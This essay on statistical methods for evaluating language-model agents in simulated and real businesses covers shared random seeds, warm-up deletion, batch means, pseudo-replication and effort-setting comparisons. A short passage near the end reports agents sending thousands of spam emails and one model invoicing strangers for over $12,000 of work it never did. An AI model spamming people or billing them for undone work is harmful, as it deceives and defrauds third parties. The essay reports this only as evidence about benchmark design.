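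Giving each component its own random generator doesn't prevent draws from shifting within a component. CEO-Bench makes a random draw for each customer in each billing period to decide whether outside circumstances force a cancellation. If all those draws come from one list, an agent with one extra customer gets different draws for every customer after that one.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for disease models in which thousands of simulated people are born, meet and infect one another. *Keeping the noise down* describes an earlier use of synchronised random numbers in disease simulation, but Klein and colleagues found no existing method that worked in general when people could join the population or interact.

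In their method, every kind of decision, such as whether a person gets infected or how long the illness lasts, has its own stream of random numbers. At each time step the program resets the stream and jumps forward by the number of steps so far, so the starting point depends only on the seed, the decision and the time step. Each person has a numbered slot and takes the draw at that position. A newborn's slot comes from a draw that belongs to a parent, so an extra birth elsewhere doesn't change it. For an event between two people, the program combines their two draws into one.

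Klein and colleagues compared this method with the usual practice of sharing a seed but taking every draw from one central list. The table shows by what factor their method reduced the number of runs needed for the same standard error.

| Comparison with no intervention | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|
| Preventing deaths from bleeding after childbirth, 10% of mothers covered | 38-fold |
| The same, 90% covered | 3-fold |
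| Vaccination, 5% of people covered | more than 10-fold |
| The same, 90% covered | about 1.2-fold |
| HIV infections averted by male circumcision, after 5 years | 24-fold |
| The same, after 20 years | 2.3-fold |
| The same, after 50 years | 1.4-fold |

The savings shrink as the two simulated histories diverge. Covering 90% of people changes many more lives than covering 5% or 10%, and after 50 years the circumcision programme has affected almost everyone in the model. Two language-model agents make different decisions from the first day and continue for hundreds of days, so they are more like the cases with small savings. But even a 1.4-fold reduction means 29% fewer runs.

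A business simulator could use the same idea by calculating each random number from the seed, the type of event, the date and the customer or supplier involved. Two agents that order from the same supplier on the same day would then get the same delay, however many other orders each had placed.

A simulator can give agents the same luck even when their odds differ. In CEO-Bench, the average number of new customers depends on the agent's advertising and reputation, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution around that average. Suppose one agent's average is 10 customers, another's is 14, and the shared random number is 0.9. The simulator can give each agent the 90th percentile of its own distribution, which is 14 customers for the first and 19 for the second. Glasserman and Yao show that this technique, called *inversion*, produces the highest possible correlation between two such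 draws.

### The model's own luck

A tester who controls the simulator can give every agent the same simulated world, but usually can't give the models the same random draws when they sample their outputs. OpenAI offers a seed setting but promises only a "best effort" to repeat an output. Microsoft warns that longer outputs are generally less reproducible even with the seed set, and a year-long run produces millions of tokens. The seed setting may also be disappearing. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI's Responses interface doesn't have the setting and its Chat Completions interface marks it as deprecated. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related sampling controls.

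A reliable seed would let a tester repeat one model's run exactly, but using the same seed with a different model wouldn't necessarily produce comparable luck.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give two models the same sampling luck. At each step, both models use the same random noise to choose a token, so if they assign the same probabilities, they choose the same token. On short benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and coding, this reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama, Mistral and Qwen models by up to 75%.

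The method requires control of the sampler, which rules out most commercial models, and it assumes that the models share a token vocabulary. The proofs that it reduces variance cover single-token answers, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to work best for similar models, such as two versions of the same one. In a year-long simulation, the two agents' texts soon differ, and the same noise then acts on different sentences about different problems. After that, there is little reason to expect the noise to help or hurt both agents together.

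If the agents share only the world, a simple additive model shows how much a tester can save. Let each final score be

expected score of the agent + effect of the world + effect of sampling

The world effect has variance σ_W² and is the same for both agents. The sampling effect has variance σ_S² and is independent for each run. The covariance between the two agents' scores is then σ_W², and their correlation is

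ρ = σ_W² / (σ_W² + σ_S²)

Sharing seeds saves a proportion of runs equal to the world's share of the total variance. For example, if the world accounts for 30% of the variance, sharing seeds saves 30% of the runs.

Suppose two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of $4,000, and their true means differ by $2,000. Single-run variance is 16 million, of which 4.8 million comes from the world and 11.2 million from sampling. The formula gives 63 runs per agent with independent seeds and 44 with shared seeds. Sharing seeds therefore saves 38 runs across the two agents, or about $18,000 if each run costs $476, Andon Labs' estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 on Vending-Bench 2.

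| World's share of variance | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63 |
| 10% | 57 |
| 30% | 44 |
| 60% | 26 |
| 90% | 7 |

The same reduction applies to Kim and Nelson's elimination procedure, which uses the variance of the difference between two agents' runs. In the earlier example with four agents, a 30% share would lower the maximum number of runs per agent from 82 to 57.

World luck's share of the variance may be much smaller than 30% in practice. The rule-based program's results varied by 1.1%, against about 11% for the steadiest models in AutoVend. If world luck affects those models as little as it affects the program, it accounts for about 1% of their variance, and pairing would barely reduce the number of runs needed. That estimate rests on three seeds, and a fixed rule may avoid situations in which a delay or a bad week would lead a model into mistakes. But sharing seeds takes no extra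 work if the simulator already supports it, so even a small reduction is worthwhile once there are enough runs to offset the lost degrees of freedom.

### One shared world or many?

Pairing agents across many seeds is different from using one seed for every agent. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times in CEO-Bench, always with seed 42. Sampling randomness still made the runs differ, enough that GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one and went bankrupt in the other two. But all three runs repeat the same simulated world, so they don't meet Vandin and colleagues' definition of independent simulations, which requires a different random seed for each run.

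The additive model hides the main risk of using one world, because it assumes that a world helps or hurts every agent equally. In reality, an agent that keeps large stocks may do best in worlds with many late deliveries, while one that orders at the last minute may do best when suppliers are punctual. An *agent-by-world interaction* is the part of a score that comes from how well a particular agent suits a particular world. Let its variance be σ_I², and assume that it is independent for each agent and each world. If an agent makes R runs in each of W worlds, the variance of its mean score is

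(σ_W² + σ_I²) / W + σ_S² / (W × R)

For the difference between two agents tested in the same worlds, the effect shared by both agents cancels, which leaves

2σ_I² / W + 2σ_S² / (W × R)

Running more repeats in the same worlds increases R, which shrinks only the sampling term, whereas adding worlds shrinks both terms. With one world and an unlimited number of runs, the variance of the difference is still 2σ_I².

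For example, let the total variance again be 16 million, with 30% from the world, 10% from the interaction and 60% from sampling. The standard error of the difference between two agents then depends on how the tester divides the runs:

| Worlds | Runs in each | Runs per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | $3,100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | $2,260 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $1,840 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | $1,600 |
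| 10 | 1 | 10 | $1,500 |

Ten runs in ten worlds give a more precise estimate of which agent is better in general than a hundred runs in one world.

A tester who uses only one world can't see this error. After 100 runs of each agent, the usual formula gives a standard error of about $440, because it counts only the variation between runs in that world. Suppose, in this example, that the two agents are equally good on average across worlds. With ten runs per agent, a test at the 5% level would find a significant difference in about 23% of worlds. With a hundred, it would find one in about 64%. Most of those differences would be real in the world tested, but extra runs would make the tester more likely to mistake them for a general advantage.

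*Belief-State Engine* (2026) tests ways to help language models plan with incomplete information, running each method on the same seeds. Its full design has 300 episode seeds with three sampling seeds for each, but its main results use 40 paired seeds with one sampling seed each. That is the best way to divide 40 runs per method. The paper's claim that shared seeds make differences in performance attributable to the method is too strong for any single pair of runs, because the model's sampling can still determine which method scores higher.

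A new seed usually takes no effort to generate, so a tester who only wants to compare agents should run each agent once per world. The spread of the paired differences already includes both the interaction and the sampling variation. Estimating the two separately takes at least two runs per world, for example five worlds with two runs each.

### Seeds that everyone knows

Using the same published seed every time makes a benchmark easy to reproduce but lets developers tune their agents to one world, even unintentionally. A developer who tries several prompts or scaffolds on the public seed and keeps the best will partly select for decisions that suit that world's demand and competitors. Records of what happens in that world can also end up in training data. Chen and colleagues published the full record of every agent's actions in CEO-Bench, which is useful for research but describes how events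 unfold under seed 42.

The rule-based baseline from Chen and colleagues, which follows a fixed plan for prices, spending and target customers and makes no calls to a language model, illustrates the problem. They tried 24 versions, each for the full 500 days on seed 42, and reported the best, which finished with $15.76 million, more than any model. If 24 equally good strategies differed only by independent, normally distributed luck, the best would finish almost two standard deviations above their common average. The versions probably differ in quality too, so luck may not explain the baseline's whole lead. The baseline also places its advertising using the simulator's own table of which channels work best for each customer group, which the models have to infer from sales data. Running the chosen version on new seeds would take little compute and would show how much of its advantage carries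 over.

A benchmark can avoid most of this by publishing some seeds for practice and keeping others secret for scoring. Every agent should run on the same secret seeds so comparisons stay paired, and the tester can publish those seeds once the round is over. If a leaderboard adds models throughout the year, switching to new seeds requires rerunning the older models, while reusing secret seeds lets developers gradually learn about them from the scores of repeated submissions. Limiting the number of submissions slows this learning.

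Readers can calculate paired intervals only if the tester publishes each agent's score on each seed. A mean and standard error for each agent are not enough, because the interval also depends on the correlation between the agents' scores.

### Suppliers played by language models

In Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' emails, so a world seed can't fix what they offer. One agent may get a lower price than another because it negotiated better, because it phrased its email differently, or because the supplier's model sampled a more generous reply. Replaying recorded replies wouldn't help, since no two agents send the same emails. The suppliers' randomness adds to the variance that pairing can't remove.

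Chen and colleagues object instead that such suppliers can reward an agent for making unrealistic verbal promises. In CEO-Bench, formulas decide almost everything. A business customer's counter-offers rise in steps towards the most it would pay for the quality on offer. The simulator draws the customer's reply time at random, and two agents can be given the same draws.

A simulator can also combine the two approaches by using rules and shared random numbers to set the price and delivery date, and a language model only to write the email. E-Commerce Bench does this for its supplier prices, so the underlying offer doesn't depend on randomness in the supplier model's output. But an agent can then no longer win a better price with an argument the rules don't cover. A tester who wants to measure that kind of negotiation has a reason to let a language model decide the offer, but will need more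 runs.

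## Can one long run replace many, and should its opening days be discarded?

A single year-long run records 365 days of sales, prices and mistakes. Using those days in place of more runs would save money, since another run can cost hundreds of dollars. Simulation analysts often do this when they want a steady-state quantity, but they have to account for the opening days being unlike the rest and for each day depending on the days before it.

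### A shop that opens empty

Suppose a simulated shop opens with empty shelves, earns nothing for 20 days and averages $50 a day after that. Its daily average over a 100-day run will be about $40, and over a 500-day run about $48, both below the long-run $50. This error is called *initialization bias*, and it comes from starting a simulation in a state unlike its long-run behaviour. More runs of the same length don't reduce it, since a thousand 100-day runs would still average about $40, with less random error.

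The usual remedy is to find the end of the warm-up and discard everything before it. Welch's graphical method dates from 1983 and comes from a different Welch than the confidence interval. Vandin and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Make several independent runs of the same length.
2. For each day, average the results across the runs.
3. Plot the daily averages, smoothing them with a moving average if they jump about.
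4. Choose the day after which the curve looks flat. If there is no such day, make more runs, or longer ones.

Averaging across runs cancels much of the luck of individual runs and leaves the warm-up they all share. But two people looking at the same plot of the average can choose different days as the end of the warm-up.

The MSER rule, which White proposed in 1997, replaces that judgement with a calculation:

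MSER(d) = Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)² / (n − d)²

Here n is the number of values in the series and d is the number discarded from the start. The sum covers the remaining values Yᵢ, and Ȳ is their mean. The analyst evaluates the formula for each possible d and picks the d that gives the lowest result. Discarding unusual opening values makes the sum much smaller, but discarding typical values mainly leaves less data, which raises the result.

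A common version, MSER-5, uses averages of five consecutive values. Suppose a shop's trade grows gradually, and its daily profit over the first 50 days has these five-day averages: $0, $20, $40, $50, $47, $52, $49, $53, $48 and $51.

| Averages discarded | Mean of the rest | MSER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $41.00 | 27.2 |
| 1 | $45.56 | 10.5 |
| 2 | $48.75 | 1.80 |
| 3 | $50.00 | 0.57 |
| 4 | $50.00 | 0.78 |
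| 5 | $50.60 | 0.69 |

The lowest value is at three, so the analyst discards the first 15 days and estimates $50 a day.

Hoad, Robinson and Davies, in *Automating Warm-up Length Estimation*, found 44 methods for estimating warm-up length in the literature and tested the six most promising on artificial data whose true warm-up they knew. Only MSER-5 did well enough to go on to a larger test with 2,016 kinds of data. MSER-5 may discard nearly everything before the last few values if those values happen to lie close together. Hoad and colleagues therefore reject any cut beyond the halfway point and take it as a sign that the run is too short.

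In *replication with deletion*, the analyst discards the same warm-up period from each of several independent runs, averages what is left of each run, and calculates an ordinary t-interval from those averages. If the analyst applies MSER to each run separately, the cut falls in a different place each time. *Interval Estimation Using Replication/Deletion and MSER Truncation* (Sánchez and White, 2011) addresses this complication. Choosing one cut from the average of all the runs avoids it.

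A simulation's output can look stable while it is still changing. Vandin and colleagues re-examined a published model of a betting market with three traders. The original study made 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps and discarded the first 90,000 steps of each. In one version of the market, those settings gave the traders 9%, 52% and 39% of the wealth. An automated test found that the warm-up lasted more than four million steps, and the long-run shares were 0%, 67% and 33%. Those figures agree with a mathematical proof that at most two of the traders can keep any wealth. The 90% intervals from the 1,000 runs were centred on the wrong values, even though they were less than a quarter of a percentage point wide.

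### Cutting one run into blocks

Replication with deletion discards a warm-up from every run, whereas *batch means* discards only one because it uses a single long run. The analyst cuts the rest of that run into equal blocks and averages each block. The block averages then replace the results of separate runs in the t-interval formula.

The blocks have to be long because neighbouring days resemble each other. A machine that runs out of cola on Monday is often still out on Tuesday. Suppose the correlation between one day's profit and the next is ρ, and the correlation between days k apart is ρᵏ. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent values that would estimate the mean equally well, is then approximately

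n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With 500 days and ρ = 0.9, the effective number of independent days is 500 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 26. If daily profit has a standard deviation of $20, an analyst who treats the days as independent will report a standard error of $0.90, when the true figure is about $3.90.

The next table shows what batch means would typically report for the same 500 days:

| Block length | Blocks | Correlation between neighbouring blocks | Standard error | 95% margin |
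|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 0.90 | $0.90 | ± $1.70 |
| 10 days | 50 | 0.53 | $2.40 | ± $4.80 |
| 25 days | 20 | 0.25 | $3.10 | ± $6.50 |
| 50 days | 10 | 0.12 | $3.50 | ± $7.90 |
| 100 days | 5 | 0.05 | $3.70 | ± $10.20 |

Short blocks are still too correlated with each other, so they make the estimate look more precise than it is. Blocks of 100 days are almost independent, but there are only five of them, so the t multiplier is large. Ten blocks of 50 days are a reasonable compromise.

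The analyst also has to check that neighbouring blocks are nearly uncorrelated, and ten blocks are too few for that. A correlation estimated from ten values has a standard error of about 0.3, so the analyst can't reliably distinguish 0.12 from 0.5. The program that Vandin and colleagues use starts with 128 blocks of 16 steps. It ignores the first four blocks and tests whether the averages of the rest are roughly normal and nearly uncorrelated. If not, it doubles the length of the blocks and of the run and tests again. For the shop above, 128 blocks of 50 days would take more than 17 simulated years, and most business benchmarks stop after one year.

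Batch means is most useful when the warm-up is long. In the betting market, replication with deletion took about three times as long as batch means to reach the same precision, even with three runs in parallel. An analyst with many processors and a short warm-up may still finish sooner with separate runs.

### Why a final balance needs whole runs

Neither method works for a terminating quantity such as the final balance that Andon Labs scores in Vending-Bench 2, because each run produces only one value. Cutting the 365 daily balances into blocks would give an interval for the average balance during the year, not the final balance. Even that interval would be invalid, because growth and bankruptcy rule out a steady state.

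Applying the warm-up methods reveals this problem. On Welch's plot, the average balance of a profitable agent never flattens. If the balance rises in a straight line, the MSER value falls with every further day discarded, so the rule picks a cutoff near the end of the run, which is rejected because it is past the halfway limit.

Discarding the first months would also change what the benchmark measures. Those months include the choice of supplier, the first prices and the most dangerous period for an agent with $500. Their effects would remain in the later data, but the decisions themselves would not be scored. Discarding the first months can also hide failures. In the earlier example, an agent goes bankrupt in 20% of runs and averages $10,000 in the rest, for a true mean of $8,000. If all the bankruptcies happen in the first three months, a tester who analyses only the runs that have later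 data will report $10,000. The 18-day run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its business closed would disappear from the results.

### Rates that might settle

Some measurements can settle during a run, such as the share of tool calls that return an error, the number of tool calls per day, and the daily profit margin of an agent whose machine is full and whose suppliers and prices no longer change much. An operator who wants to know how often an established agent makes mistakes can reasonably discard its opening weeks and use batch means on the rest.

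The operator first has to test for drift. A simple test compares average daily profit in the first and second halves of the remaining days, using standard errors that allow for correlation between days. This test has low power. With the 500 days in the example above, each half is worth about 13 independent values, so the standard error of the difference is about $7.80, and daily profit would have to shift by about $22 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and agents in these simulations often do change, as they did in the original Vending-Bench runs where sales stopped early.

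Memory files cause a problem that the correlation check can't detect. Suppose an agent writes a wrong delivery rule into its notes in the first week and follows it for the rest of the year. The mistake raises the error rate in every block by about the same amount. Correlation measures whether blocks rise and fall together around the run's own mean, so a constant shift doesn't affect it, and the blocks can look independent even though they all share the same mistake.

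The variance of one run's average shows how much this matters:

σ_run² + σ_block² / k

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of the level at which different runs settle, σ_block is the standard deviation of block averages within a run, and k is the number of blocks. The batch means method estimates only the second term. Suppose runs settle at error rates with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and each run has ten independent blocks whose averages have a standard deviation of 1 point. Batch means will give a standard error of about 0.3 points for one run's average, but the standard error of that average as an estimate of the agent's usual error rate is about 1.5 points. Averaging five such runs would reduce it to about 0.7 points.

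A context reset clears the model's conversation, but the notes, stock and customers carry over, so the stretches between resets aren't independent. If the agent makes more mistakes just after each reset, the resets can also create a cycle in its performance, and each block should then cover several whole cycles.

In another version of Vandin and colleagues' betting market, runs settle at different levels. One of two traders eventually takes all the money, early luck decides which, and the price then fluctuates around either 0.2 or 0.5 for the rest of the run. Batch means on one long run gave an average price of 0.498. Replication with deletion on 2,604 runs gave 0.426, which implies that about three-quarters of the runs ended near 0.5. The single run passed the tests for normality and low correlation even though it covered only one of the two possible outcomes.

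They use the comparison as a test. If one long run and many separate runs give clearly different averages, the process isn't *ergodic*, meaning that a single run, however long, doesn't show the full range of behaviour. In a version of the market where both traders survive, the two methods gave similar averages, 0.4027 and 0.4035. The test needs many separate runs, so it can't justify skipping them. But a developer who has already made many runs of an agent can use it to decide whether one long run is enough for later monitoring.

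### Agents that share a world

*Pseudo-replication*, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984, means counting observations from one experimental unit as if they came from separate units. Treating 365 daily profits from one run as 365 independent results is pseudo-replication. So is treating several agents in the same simulated market as separate runs, since one agent's sale may be another's lost customer. Andon Labs' four Vending-Bench Arena games produced twelve scores but only four observations of a three-way contest.

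*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested what happens when copies of one model talk to each other. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions, except for a private brief favouring one view of a budget. They talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide $10 million of community grants or, in a second scenario, $5 million for retraining workers. Each agent took a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after the conversations.

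The researchers added up the changes in each agent's five trait scores. In the grants scenario, the total averaged 1.68 points over eight runs in which agents talked to each other and 0.76 over five runs in which they had the same briefs but never talked. In the retraining scenario, the averages were 1.63 and 0.71. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.0008 and p = 0.0039).

A change in the average doesn't by itself show that agents within a run depend on one another, because eight agents working separately could all change in the same way. In a further control, agents wrote about as much as the talking agents but worked alone. Their scores changed by 1.45 and 1.43 points, and the additional effect of having partners was not significant in either scenario. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation between agents that comes from differences between runs,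 is more direct evidence of dependence. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at between −0.08 and 0.13. The low end of that range shows no sign of dependence, but at the high end, counting eight agents as independent overstates the effective sample size 1.91 times, so they are equivalent to about four independent agents.

Their recommendation to count each interacting group as one run is still sound, since so few runs can't rule out a stronger dependence. The experiment with solitary agents suggests that a long history of an agent's own writing can change how it responds to unrelated questions. The agent may therefore behave differently in the early and late blocks used for batch means.

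For five other models, the study made three runs with conversation and three without in each scenario. It compared the two groups with a permutation test, which checks how unusual the observed difference is among all the ways of relabelling the runs. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. With three runs per agent, a common number in business benchmarks, no difference in scores between two agents could be significant at the 5% level on this test.

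In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) treated each whole run as one observation. They simulated 30 days of a technology forum 30 times, whereas nearly all such studies report a single run, according to reviews they cite. They compared the runs with a real forum on the site Voat. Because the real forum had only one history, they cut it into 30 separate 30-day windows. This resembles batch means and has the same limitation, since the windows show how much that forum varied from month to month but not how differently another forum with the same rules might have developed.

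### Project Vend, a shop with one history

Real businesses have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude called Claudius with help from Andon Labs. The shop lost money at first, but by the end of 2025 it had largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

Discarding the early losses as a warm-up and averaging the later weeks would not estimate a steady state, because the shop kept changing and was still improving. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also rewrote the instructions, added customer records and better stock information, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic notes that there was no clean break between the two phases. The customers changed too, as staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report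 August 2025* (2025) said that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention by its own team. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the Anthropic shop was doing well after six months, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better.

A single run also makes it hard to tell which change helped. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite the manager. Weekly accounts can't show whether the manager helped, because the weeks with the manager also differed in other ways.

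An operator who can't repeat a deployment can still randomise within it, for example by tossing a coin each month to decide whether the manager is active. Each month then provides some evidence about the manager's effect, although store credits and notes carry over from one month to the next. The result would apply only to this shop and its customers. Estimating how much results vary between shops run by the same agent would take several shops, each with a separate copy of the agent and its own memory.

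### Fifteen real businesses in one week

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 per company. For each one, the model had to think up a product, build a website and find real customers. The companies opened on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), and all fifteen lost money.

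| Model | Loss of each business | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | $171 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | $73 |

The Welch interval for Astra's advantage over Fable runs from about −$100 to $325, so these results don't show which model loses less. Almost half of Fable's total loss came from one company, which printed funeral programmes. With these spreads, confirming a true difference of $113 would take about 24 businesses per model. Astra's advantage over Neon is better supported, with an interval of about $40 to $290.

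These intervals treat each model's five businesses as independent, which is only partly true. All the businesses traded in the same few days before Christmas, and all twelve sales came through Google Ads, so they are in effect repeated runs on one world seed. If Andon Labs launched another fifteen companies in March, they would face a different market. We would therefore learn more about the models from several small rounds at different times of year than from one large round.

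The 77 hours also cover little beyond the opening. A new company pays for advertising before it has customers, so a short test favours an agent that spends almost nothing. Astra came first without making a sale, while Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' remark that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. The ranking by profit is legitimate as a score for a run that ends at 77 hours, but it is very weak evidence of which companies would be profitable after six months.

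Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. None earned any revenue. The agents sent 2,797 spam emails, and Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. The models can therefore behave this way, but one run per model is too few to tell how often they do, because thousands of emails from one agent may all follow from a single early decision to send them.

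## Why do comparisons of effort settings reverse when they are repeated?

Raising an agent's effort setting usually makes each run more expensive, so a buyer needs to know whether it also improves the results. Published comparisons conflict. One possible reason is chance, because few comparisons include enough runs to reliably rank two similar settings. Another is that extra reasoning may help up to a point and then do harm. The effect may also depend on the task, the scaffold or a limit on steps, tokens or time, so accurate tests under different conditions could produce different rankings.

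### What an effort setting changes

Higher effort affects both how much a model writes at each step and how many steps it takes. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured eight models' costs on the tasks each model solved at every effort level. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, the highest level they tested. The model's average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Each extra call adds to the cost because it processes the accumulated history again.

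Turning reasoning off can make runs more expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

A longer history also fills the context window sooner. The scaffold then has to *compact* it, usually by replacing older messages with a summary that can lose details. High-effort runs are also more likely to reach a limit on steps, tokens, time or money. For SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues followed a scoring rule that counts a correct solution as a failure if the run cost more than $5.

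Effort can change what an agent attempts. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve how a model learns, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest. Of the 19 results that scored zero, 12 came from the two lowest settings and two from the two highest. Effort settings can therefore differ in how often runs fail and how widely scores vary, as well as in average score.

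Setting names such as "low" and "high" don't form a common scale across models. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as office colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort averaged six reasoning tokens per run and passed 55.1% of the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort averaged 41,299 tokens and passed 55.3% of the time. The benchmark treats each of its 20 pairings of a model and an effort setting as a separate configuration, and a leaderboard should do the same.

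Changing the effort setting can reorder the models. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) gave eleven models 20 programming tickets, first at default effort and then at maximum. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from third place to sixth, and GPT-5.6 Luna rose from last to fifth as its success rate went from 0% to 27%. Small changes may be noise. If each model attempted each ticket three times, which would fit the percentages, Gemini's fall from 28% to 23% is a difference of three successes in 60 attempts.

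### How often chance puts two settings in the wrong order

Suppose one setting is truly better by Δ, and single runs at both settings have a standard deviation of σ. With n runs per setting, the difference between the means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The worse setting comes out ahead when chance pushes that difference below zero. If the means are roughly normal, the probability is

Φ(−Δ / (σ√(2/n)))

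where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column of the table gives the chance that two separate comparisons of the same size disagree. If each is wrong with probability p, that chance is 2p(1 − p).

| Runs per setting | Wrong order, gap of ¼σ | Wrong order, gap of ½σ | Wrong order, gap of σ | Two comparisons disagree, gap of ½σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 36% | 24% | 46% |
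| 3 | 38% | 27% | 11% | 39% |
| 5 | 35% | 21% | 6% | 34% |
| 10 | 29% | 13% | 1% | 23% |
| 30 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | 5% |

When each effort setting is run once and the gap between settings is half a standard deviation, repeating the comparison is almost as likely to reverse the result as to confirm it.

Potatmitis and colleagues found the same effect on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. The best reasoning strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, about what the formula gives for a gap of one standard deviation.

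Andon Labs runs each model five times on Vending-Bench 2. With that many runs, two settings of an agent with a typical spread and a true gap of $1,000 would come out in the wrong order 10% of the time if the leaderboard's ± is a standard deviation, or 29% of the time if it is a standard error.

Adding runs to an existing comparison can also change the leader. If two settings are equally good, the one ahead after n₁ runs each will be behind after n₂ runs each with probability arccos(√(n₁/n₂)) / π, with the angle in radians. The order reverses 32% of the time when going from three runs to ten, and 25% of the time when going from five to ten.

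Bankruptcies can make the formula greatly underestimate the chance of a wrong order. Suppose medium effort always earns $9,000, while high effort goes bankrupt in 20% of runs and otherwise earns $10,000, for a mean of $8,000. Medium is better on average, but high wins 80% of one-run comparisons. The formula gives this wrong order a 40% chance. With five runs, high still has the higher average 33% of the time, because that is how often none of its runs goes bankrupt.

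With three settings, chance also produces convincing patterns. If low, medium and high effort are equally good, their scores are equally likely to come out in any of six orders. Scores rise with effort one time in six, fall with effort one time in six, and peak or dip at medium the rest of the time.

### What the published comparisons support

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000. Four models were tested with more and less reasoning, which gave 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. More reasoning produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties.

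This result is weaker than the large number of attempts suggests, because the count rests on 36 comparisons that share models and tasks. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, at least 21 would go against higher effort about 20% of the time, even without ties. The count is good evidence that more reasoning doesn't always help, but weak evidence that it usually hurts. The high setting for the Claude models was also modest, at 4,096 reasoning tokens.

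FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports results on more than 150 web research tasks:

| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 to $0.46 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 to $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 |

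GPT-5 scored 48.6% at medium effort, and FutureSearch calls the steady decline in its scores across three effort settings the most striking pattern. If the three settings were equally good, chance alone would produce a steady decline in one test out of six. FutureSearch also gives the total drop as three points, although its table shows 1.5.

The article doesn't give the number of runs. With one run per setting, a two-point gap would be significant only if the standard deviation between runs of the same setting were below about 0.7 points. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points over 500 tasks, and scores on a 150-task benchmark would usually vary more. The losses for GPT-5 and Gemini could therefore be noise, and so could the 1.9-point gain for Claude 4.6 Opus, which FutureSearch considers meaningful. The increases in cost are much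 larger, so they are less likely to be noise.

Potatmitis and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times in their main study but only ten times per setting when they varied effort on three models. Output tokens rose steadily with effort, while the differences in quality were not statistically reliable. Ten runs per setting give 80% power only for differences of at least 1.25 standard deviations and would detect a difference of half a standard deviation about 20% of the time. The experiment makes a large gain unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

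Some gains from higher effort are well supported. In CoworkerBench, increasing effort from low to the highest setting raised the pass rate by 26.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both differences were significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### A Vending-Bench comparison without run counts

There seems to be no well-documented case of a long simulation in which adding runs changed which effort setting led, with run counts reported before and after. According to the formulas, such reversals should be common, but published results don't show how often they happen.

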